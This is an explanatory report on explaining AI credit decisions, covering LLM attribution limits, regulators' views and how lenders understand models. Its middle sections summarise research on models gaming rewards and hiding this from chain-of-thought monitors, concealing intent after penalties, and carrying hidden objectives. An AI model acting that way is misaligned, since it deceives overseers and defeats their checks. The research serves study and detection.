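SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals work best on a model that has a fixed list of features and gives the same number every time. An LLM has no such list, and its output can differ from one run to the next. In an October 2026 survey of 196 UK financial firms, generative AI, which includes LLMs, made up 56% of the AI systems reported (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). Few firms let these systems decide customers' cases, and no more than 9% expected to use AI agents (software that uses an LLM to carry out tasks) to approve customer outcomes within the next year.

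Suppose the lender goes further than most and gives an LLM each applicant's whole file, including bank statements, a letter from their employer and notes of a phone call. The lender then asks the LLM to recommend approval or refusal and to draft a letter giving the reasons.

### Why feature attributions transfer poorly

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software could treat each token as a feature, but the results would be hard to use. For example, removing "not" from "The applicant has not missed a payment" reverses the meaning. The software could therefore correctly attribute a large share of the recommendation to "not", but this wouldn't help the applicant.

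The lender could use paragraphs as features instead. A file with 40 paragraphs has about 1.1 trillion combinations, so the software would have to work from a sample of them. Removing one paragraph can also make the next one meaningless, for example if the next one begins "This debt". Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) point out in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* that most attribution methods assume a table of predefined features and can't naturally handle free text. Krishna and colleagues found far more disagreement among such methods on news articles than on tables.

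The Shapley calculation also needs a number to divide among the inputs. For the recommendation, the lender could use the probability the LLM gives to the word "refuse". The letter has no equivalent, because an LLM produces it one token at a time and each token has its own probability. A 300-word letter would need at least 300 sets of attributions. Using the probability of the whole letter wouldn't work either, because "your debts are too high" and "you owe too much" count as different outputs even though they give the same reason.

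LLMs usually choose each token at random according to these probabilities. If the LLM recommends refusal in seven runs out of ten, an attribution can explain why the chance of refusal is 70%, but not why an applicant whose file went through once was refused. Providers often let customers reduce the randomness, but answers can still vary a little because of how the servers group their calculations.

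### What organisations can examine instead

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM's stated reasons | Claims that staff can check against the file | Whether those reasons produced the answer | The output |
| Written step-by-step reasoning | Facts and steps the LLM wrote down before answering | Influences it left out | The full text, which some providers replace with a summary |
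| Citations to documents | Whether a source supports a claim | Whether the answer depended on that source | The documents |
| Logs of an agent's actions | What the agent looked up, changed or sent | Why it did so | Software that records every action |
| Tracing of internal computation | Which internal signals affected the answer | Most of what happens with a long text | The model's parameters |

When someone asks an LLM for its reasons, it generates more text without consulting a record of how it reached the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives a clear example. The researchers asked the LLM Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the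 method children learn at school.

Stated reasons can still be useful. If the draft letter mentions three late payments in 2025, a loan officer can look for them in the bank statements.

Citations make an LLM's stated reasons easier to check. Many organisations use software that searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the LLM works from. If the LLM cites section 4 of the lending policy as grounds for refusing a loan, the loan officer can read section 4 and see whether it supports refusal. To find out whether the recommendation depended on that section, the lender can rerun the application several times without it. But if the LLM still recommends refusal, the cause could be a similar rule elsewhere in the policy.

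Logs are the most reliable way to find out what an agent did, provided the software around the LLM writes them, not the LLM itself. If an agent's report mentions an employer's letter, but the letter wasn't in the prompt and the log has no request for that file, the agent can't have used it. If the log does contain the request, it still doesn't show whether the letter affected the report.

Tracing comes closest to identifying what causes an answer. Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute whose internal signals mostly respond to something recognisable, such as Texas, and mapped which signals triggered which. A question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a signal for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in signals for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a heat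 map because changing a step in the computation changed the answer as predicted.

However, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, and a loan file may have thousands. A lender that uses an LLM over the internet can't use the method, because the provider keeps the parameters private. A lender that runs a downloadable LLM on its own computers has the parameters, but would also need specialists.

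### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning has an advantage over an explanation produced afterwards, because it becomes part of the LLM's input and can affect the answer. But the answer can also depend on information that never appears in the reasoning.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced that answer. They tested two models, both now obsolete, by adding misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was option A, and in others, the user suggested a wrong answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them. In another test, models gave answers that matched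 social stereotypes and justified those answers with other details of the case.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

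Hints like these are easy to use without writing anything down. When a task takes many steps, an LLM may have to write some of them out to get it right. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested such tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and found that models needed a lot of help to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a monitor that read the reasoning caught much more misbehaviour than one that saw only actions and answers. Written reasoning can therefore help a lender find faults even though it is an unreliable record of why one applicant was refused. But the influences a lender would most want to rule out, such as an applicant's name or postcode, are more like the hints, because they could affect a recommendation without any written steps.

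Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent but went on cheating, and the researchers advise against strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning. Google described a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A bank that trained its own LLM to produce reasoning its compliance staff liked could cause the same problem while making the reasoning look better.

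A deployer can test for hidden influences without seeing inside the network. Suppose the lender runs one file 100 times and gets 70 refusals, then changes only the applicant's name and gets 85 in another 100 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred, so the name probably matters, even if the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it. But the lender has to know which details to test, and a file contains many besides the name.

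### Explaining before deciding

Cheng and colleagues tried to tie explanations to decisions through training. Their system writes its reasoning, then an explanation, and only then approves or denies a mortgage. They further trained Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable LLM, on US mortgage records and rewarded the whole sequence when the decision matched the lender's actual decision. They then trained a second set of parameters to make explanations for consumers more polite and easier to read.

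This improved the decisions a lot. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for prompts that asked for an explanation aimed at experts or consumers.

| Model | Expert prompt | Consumer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.771 |
| Cheng and colleagues' system | 0.897 | 0.893 |

Models built from decision trees still did slightly better. Loan professionals found the new system's explanations more relevant to risk than those of the untrained Qwen model, and consumers found them clearer, fairer and more trustworthy.

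None of these ratings measures faithfulness. A correct decision earns the reward even if the explanation before it had no effect on it, so the training may encourage faithful explanations but can't guarantee them. The mortgage records contain lenders' decisions, not whether borrowers repaid, so the system learned to imitate past lenders, including any who treated applicants unfairly.

Another difficulty is that changing the audience in a prompt can change the decision as well as the wording of the explanation, as Cheng and colleagues warn. GPT-5's two scores differ, so if both prompts used the same applications, it must have decided some of them differently depending on who would read the explanation. The loan model's score, by contrast, stays at 0.34 however often the lender rewrites the letter.

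### Turning SHAP values into prose

A lender can avoid this problem by keeping its ordinary credit model and using an LLM only to put the SHAP values into words. In *Tell Me a Story!* (2023), more than 90% of the members of the public surveyed found such explanations convincing. Unlike a chart, an LLM can also answer follow-up questions or write in the applicant's language.

But a convincing account may not match the figures. For the refused applicant, the LLM would receive a share of 0.13 for high debt and 0.11 for late payments, measured against someone with neither problem. It might write:

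"We refused your application mainly because your debts are high for your income, so you would struggle with the repayments. Late payments played a minor part. To be approved, you would need to reduce your debts and pay on time."

This is fluent, and most of it is wrong:

- The model doesn't use income.
- It predicts that people with high debt default more often, but it contains nothing about why.
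- The two shares are almost equal, so late payments were not minor.
- Low debt alone would have led to approval, so the applicant doesn't need to do both.

The text also leaves out the comparison with an applicant who has neither problem, without which the shares have no meaning.

Software can catch some of these errors. *How Good Is My Story?* (2024) describes a method in which a second LLM extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text. A program can then compare them with the original SHAP figures, which would expose a swapped order or a wrong number. The example above correctly ranks debt first but makes a claim about income that has no basis in the input, so the lender would also need a check for such claims. A lender with a few dozen possible reasons could avoid these problems by writing a sentence for each one in advance.

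### When the provider changes the model

The lender can store every version of its loan model, but not an LLM that runs on a provider's computers. Providers often offer dated versions that stay fixed, but they later withdraw them, and customers have to move to a new version by a deadline. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a discussion of how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice. The consortium is a group of firms and experts that the Bank and the FCA bring together.

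Withdrawal also affects appeals, because nobody can run a refused applicant's file through the old LLM again. The lender's only evidence will be what it saved at the time, so it needs to keep the full prompt, the retrieved passages, the settings and the output.

The lender can change the system's behaviour without changing the LLM. Adding "be brief" to the instructions might make the LLM drop the second reason from a letter. If someone adds a new lending policy to the document store without removing the old one, the answer may depend on which one the search finds. The Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium discussed how the PRA's principles for managing models apply to prompts and retrieval as well as to the LLM itself. The Bank reports that by June, members were stressing that firms need to test both the whole system and each part, because suppliers can update the parts independently.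 This matters most for agents that pass work to one another. In October 2025, members had described how hard it is to find where drift occurs in such a chain, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025).

The basic test is to run the same cases before and after every change, but the results can mislead if every case has the same correct answer. The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. But every number in the test was prime. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. The lender's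 test cases should therefore include both applicants it ought to approve and applicants it ought to refuse.

The lender should also compare results case by case. An LLM might get 180 of 200 cases right both before and after an update, even though the update corrected 12 errors and introduced 12 new ones, and the new errors might all involve self-employed applicants.

Because an LLM's answers can vary between runs, one run per case isn't enough. If the LLM makes a serious mistake on a certain file in 3% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 74% of the time. The lender would need about 100 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

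A refusal letter has no single correct wording, so people have to grade it. They will be more consistent if they answer specific questions, such as whether every reason in the letter also appears in the file. Two people should grade the same letters separately, but they can often agree by chance. If each passes 90 letters out of 100, they would agree on about 82 even if they chose which ones at random, so agreement on 85 would be a poor result. A second LLM could grade thousands of letters overnight, but the lender would have to check its grades against people's and repeat the check whenever that LLM changed.

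Many firms don't regularly monitor or review their AI. DIGIT reports that in the October survey, 94% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. 34% of firms named limited transparency as an obstacle to using other companies' AI.

### How firms and supervisors are responding

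In late 2025, the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers. Several participants said that validation can't continue in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread, because tracing how inputs lead to outputs is no longer workable for such models. They wanted validation to depend less on understanding how a complex model works inside and more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. They also doubted that a person could check every step an agent takes (Bank of England, 2026). These firms would save money if supervisors expected less explanation, but the evidence on written reasoning suggests they are right that these models are hard to explain.

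The AI Consortium set up a workshop on explainability and transparency in generative AI. By October 2025, its members had noted that people often used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Some warned against spending too long on definitions and wanted the industry to build models that are explainable from the outset. The workshop chose a definition based on outcomes, which by June 2026 covered understanding how decisions are made and whether a system behaves as intended. The workshop used a case study on quality assurance to show how firms could meet this standard with human review, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and documented decisions that an auditor can check.

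Members also said that firms often rate generative AI as high-risk under the PRA's principles, which makes it hard to match the controls to the use. An LLM that summarises meetings could get much the same controls as one that recommends refusing loans. Members at the workshop suggested taking account of safeguards such as clear limits on what the system may do. One member proposed separate guides for developers and deployers because they face different problems. The Bank of England warns against reading members' views as a sign of future policy. The consortium planned to publish its final conclusions later in 2026.

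The FCA explains how its existing rules apply to AI and has avoided creating special ones. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's October guidance focuses on customer treatment, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

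According to the OCC, the request for information that US bank regulators announced alongside SR 26-2 will cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's November framework for examiners explicitly includes credit decisions. Its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, and documentation and auditability, but none is devoted to explainability by name.

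Testing outcomes may be enough for an LLM that summarises phone calls, but a US lender must give specific reasons when it refuses credit, and 1,000 successful tests don't supply the reasons for one refusal. The lender could instead have the LLM only extract facts from the file, such as the number of late payments, with a quotation for each, and let the four-row loan model make the decision. The refusal letter would then give the actual reasons for the decision, and the loan officer could check the quotations for errors, such as a late payment copied from another customer's statement. The consortium discussed a similar separation, with fixed controls between an LLM's reasoning and the system's actions.

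## Does the organisation as a whole understand its models?

A loan officer who checks an LLM's quotations against an applicant's file does one small part of the work behind a lending decision. Other people chose the model, tested it, set the cut-off and approved its use. Suppose someone who moved to the country last month applies for a loan. The loan model gives an empty credit file its best score, 0.10. Its developers know this but never see the application, while the loan officer, who knows that the applicant has just arrived, doesn't know how the model treats empty files. The loan goes through because nobody combines the two facts, which together would be enough reason to stop and check.

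### Who could pass the four tests?

For a lender that buys its loan model from a software company, the four tests of understanding might turn out like this:

| Group | Predict the output | Notice errors | Say what would change a decision | Know when not to use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's developers | Yes | In the model, but not in applicants' records | They know what would change the score, but not the lender's cut-off | For the uses they had in mind |
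| The lender's validators | If they can run the model | Across many cases | If they can run the model | Yes, as of their last review |
| Loan officers | In familiar cases | In single records, if they have time | Sometimes, from experience | If somebody has told them the limits |
| Managers | Refusal rates, but not single cases | Late, through losses and complaints | No, although they can move the cut-off | If the validators' warnings reach them |
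| The board | No | Only if somebody reports them | No | In broad terms |

These are rough guesses, and a small lender where one person does several of these jobs might do better. Not everyone needs all four abilities. A board doesn't need to predict individual scores, but it should know which decisions depend on the model and who can switch it off. Questions are harder to answer when they require knowledge from two groups. To tell the refused applicant that low debt would have led to approval, a loan officer needs the score for a changed application from the provider and the cut-off from the manager.

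### How knowledge gets lost

Some knowledge of the model never reaches the lender. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that when several companies share responsibility for a model, each may not understand the parts outside its own area, because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy. To protect trade secrets, the provider may not tell the lender how debt and late payments interact in the model, and the lender may not tell the provider how many borrowers defaulted.

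An organisation can also lose its understanding of a model when staff leave. Suppose two employees know why the lender set its cut-off at 0.20, and 15% of staff leave each year. After five years, each has a 44% chance of still being there, and there is a 31% chance that both have gone. The model doesn't contain the reason for the cut-off, so nobody can recover it from there.

Summaries also lose knowledge, and this loss is harder to notice. A validator might write, "The model gives applicants with no credit history its best score, and we have no evidence that they are low-risk." The report to the risk committee shortens this to "limited data for some customer segments". The board sees a page on which 19 of the lender's 20 models are green and this one is amber. Each summary is accurate, but a director who reads only the last one has no reason to ask about applicants with no credit history.

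### What firms report about themselves

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms in 2024. Those using AI, or planning to within three years, were asked how well they understood the AI they used. Only 34% claimed "complete understanding", while 46% said they had "partial understanding", mainly because they knew less about third-party models than about their own.

Nobody tested these answers. The question was about the whole firm, but whoever filled in the form answered on its behalf, and a head of data science and a branch manager at the same bank might well have given different answers. A firm could also claim complete understanding because it had only two simple models.

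Other survey answers suggest where the gaps are. Third parties supplied 64% of the AI uses in risk and compliance, about twice the share for firms as a whole. The people who check other departments' models therefore often rely on models built outside the firm. Firms also expected the risk from embedded or "hidden" models to grow. A firm may not know that software it bought years ago now contains a model, so it can't count that model when it rates its own understanding.

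When the Bank of England and the FCA repeated the survey in 2026, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier, DIGIT reports. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经 relaying a Financial Times story. The figures are again self-reported and come from about 100 firms. They don't show that understanding has fallen since 2024, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI, not just what it had bought.

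A firm that wants more information about a supplier's model may struggle to secure it by contract. At the Bank of England's meetings with firms, participants said that negotiations were slow because AI suppliers were not always familiar with the rules regulated firms must follow (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Some expected the market to produce minimum standards eventually, and several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree them sooner. Some also thought it might become harder to change suppliers once agents built on one company's model are used throughout a firm's core business. A firm that only then discovers how little it knows about the model may be unable to switch.

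The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of 131 AI vendors rated their financial clients as having little or no expertise in using explanation tools. Vendors that sell such expertise have an incentive to rate their clients' expertise as low, but the firms' own answers were not much more encouraging. When the Centre asked 340 firms whether they used explanation methods, 23% were unsure or said the question didn't apply to them.

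### The Apple Card

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service staff couldn't explain the difference and attributed it to the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said something similar had happened to him and his wife. Many people concluded that the model discriminated against women.

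Apple designed the card, but Goldman Sachs issued it and made the credit decisions. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the bank and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. When it looked into individual complaints, the bank gave lawful reasons for those decisions, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Some couples had assumed that sharing their finances would entitle them to the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each person's own credit record. Someone who spends on a partner's card may have little credit history of their own.

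The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. US lenders must explain a refusal of credit, but usually not the size of a new customer's limit, so these customers had no letter giving reasons for theirs.

The case is unusual because an outsider checked what the organisation knew. The bank could explain the limits, but the people answering customers could not. An explanation on the day of the complaint might have resolved it for one couple. The department still needed data on all the applicants to determine whether the model treated women worse in general, because a bank can give each woman a true and lawful reason while its model disadvantages women overall.

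### Cheap, reassuring and defensible

Organisations have reasons to prefer explanations that add little to their understanding, the most obvious being cost. Once the software is running, an attribution costs almost nothing, whereas a lender that refuses 10,000 people a month would need about 30 full-time staff to spend half an hour checking each refusal.

A manager who approved a model also has little reason to welcome an explanation that casts doubt on that decision. An explanation based on late payments is reassuring because everyone expects them to matter. If the explanation involves an odd feature, such as having a personal loan but no credit card, somebody has to investigate, and the launch may slip by a month.

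A lender's compliance department may prefer to give rejected applicants a reason that has caused no trouble in thousands of earlier letters. If the real reason is the default rate among people who went to the applicant's university, stating it could prompt a complaint, a newspaper story or a lawsuit, while "insufficient credit history" probably won't. Giving a false reason is illegal, but the applicant is unlikely ever to find out.

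Lenders have a financial incentive to find some errors, since bad loans cost them money, but they have less incentive to find people they wrongly refused. A cut-off of 0.20 for the predicted probability of default makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as a repaid loan earns, because the expected gain at that point is 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 4 = 0. Wrongly refusing someone then costs the lender a quarter as much as wrongly approving someone, and that loss never appears in the accounts.

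A lender also has less reason to pay for understanding a supplier's model if it expects to share the blame with the supplier. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be mainly accountable for harm from AI, 38% of regulators chose the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often wanted to decide case by case. Responsibility is spread out within firms too. In the 2024 UK survey, most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for their AI.

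### Is a human reviewer enough?

Many organisations answer doubts about a model by having an employee approve its recommendations, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, began to question this arrangement and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. IFoA's *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), a report for the actuarial profession, raises similar doubts. Its author remarked that a human in the loop "is not the same as human control" (Jones (2026), in *70% of financial services leaders says AI prevents greatest risk to sector*).

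The experiments on individuals support these doubts, since people often accepted wrong advice even when they could see how the model had reached it. Heavy workloads make this more likely. A loan officer reviewing 100 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is too little time to phone another lender.

An organisation can't easily tell from its records whether the review works. If officers overrule the model in 2% of cases, the model may be right in the other 98%, or the officers may have stopped reading the cases.

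Making a senior manager accountable for the whole system avoids some of this, because the manager can choose controls that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as a limit on how much the model may lend without a second check. But accountability only gives the manager a reason to learn about the model, and it may come too late for a person the model has already refused. A reviewer with enough time, the applicant's documents and the authority to overrule the model can still catch the late payments that belong to someone else.

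### Explain, test or justify?

Many regulators think nobody can hold an organisation to account for decisions it can't explain. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of 125 regulators called explainability important or critical for achieving their objectives. The best argument for this view is that a model that is right 98% of the time is still wrong about somebody, and that person can't use the model's overall accuracy to contest the decision. Without reasons, officials may also stop questioning the output. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on opaque risk assessments because "computer said so", and the assessments contributed to discrimination against families.

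But an explanation is useful for accountability only if someone can check it and overturn the decision. The organisation chooses which explanation to give, and several can be true of the same refusal. In the Apple Card case, the department didn't have to accept the bank's account of its model, because it could compare the results for men and women itself.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues, by contrast, that when causal knowledge is as incomplete as it often is in medicine, verifying that a system's results are good matters more than explaining how it gets them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium is still not fully understood. Medicine has also often adopted treatments because of a convincing theory that turned out to be wrong. *The False Hope of Current Approaches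 to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly recommends thorough validation instead of explanations of single cases, which may give doctors false reassurance, though it says explanation methods can help developers find faults.

This is a strong argument where good tests exist, but credit and hospital models are rarely tested the way drugs are. In a drug trial, researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo, then compare the results. A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Tests can also share the model's error, as they would have with the pneumonia models that rated asthma as protective. The researchers discovered that problem by reading a model.

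Górski wants organisations to justify their decisions. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion from the grounds they offer for it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity, moods or hunches behind the ruling. A judge who consults an expert can't just write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that uses a credit score should meet the same standard. He calls purely technical explanations for consumers a "regulatory fiction", because companies can comply on paper without telling people anything they can use.

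Górski bases this partly on the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment whenever it involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The explanation must cover the logic of the processing and its significance and effects. Consumers can also give their point of view. Górski argues that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring because the directive already gives consumers a right to an explanation.

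Telling an applicant which rule they failed is more useful than giving them an attribution of 0.13. If the lender writes, "We don't lend to people whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income, and yours would be 47%," the applicant can check the 47% and argue that 40% is too strict.

The danger is that the lender can find a respectable justification for a decision it made on other grounds. The loan model doesn't use income, so the letter would give a false reason for the refusal, and a US lender could not lawfully send it. Górski suggests that an LLM constrained by logical rules could draft justifications, but it could produce an equally fluent argument for approving the same person.

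A justification is more convincing if it binds the lender. If the applicant shows that the true figure is 35%, the lender should approve the loan, even if the model still recommends refusal. An auditor could also count how many approved applicants would have repayments above 40% of their income. If there are many, the 40% rule was not the real reason for the refusal.

### Testing the organisation

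An organisation could find out what its staff understand by setting them tasks.

The lender could test whether loan officers, validators and managers can predict the model's output by showing them past applications and asking what the model decided. The test would need a balanced set of cases, because if the model approves 85 in 100 applicants, someone who always answers "approve" will score about 85% on a random sample. With ten approvals and ten refusals, a person who guesses has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Including applications with empty credit files would show who knows about the model's weakness there.

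The lender could plant a fault in a test application, such as a late payment by someone else with the same name, and see whether anyone notices before a decision goes out. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using X-ray software that adds images of weapons to pictures of real bags and records whether the screeners spot them. The lender's test would also show whether officers who rarely overrule the model are reading the files.

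A lender can test whether it understands its model as an organisation by asking an employee who had nothing to do with the original decision to answer an appeal against a six-month-old refusal. The employee has to find out which version of the model made the decision, check the applicant's data, and say what would have changed the result. If they can do this only by phoning a particular developer, the lender will lose the ability to answer such appeals when that developer leaves.

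Banks and hospitals have published little about tests of this kind. The experiment in which data scientists missed most of the planted problems tested them individually. AI developers have come closer to testing teams. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained an LLM to exploit the errors of the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts and read the replies, did not. With so few teams, this result is only suggestive, but a lender that uses a supplier's LLM usually has no more access than the fourth team had.

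Supervisors may eventually have their own tools for examining models. *Project Noor*, led from Hong Kong by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, aims to build a prototype that lets supervisors check how transparent, fair and robust a firm's model is. Its partners are the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA. Firms remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project is not meant to set standards. According to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*, the partners planned to consult banks and AI companies over 12 months. Supervisors need enough technical knowledge to challenge firms that use advanced models, even if they can't build such models themselves.

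The BIS Innovation Hub listed the project as ongoing in August 2025. According to its contribution to the Cambridge report, it had held workshops with central banks, supervisors and financial firms by April 2026, and the prototype was still a goal. Participants said that some firms and regulators had experience with explanation methods but used them in different ways and had no common language for discussing the results. A shared tool could help with that. Supervisors would also no longer have to rely on whichever explanation a firm preferred, though the methods inside the tool would have the same weaknesses as they do elsewhere. The tool would examine models, not staff, so a supervisor could use it on the loan model without learning that no loan officer knows about the empty credit files.
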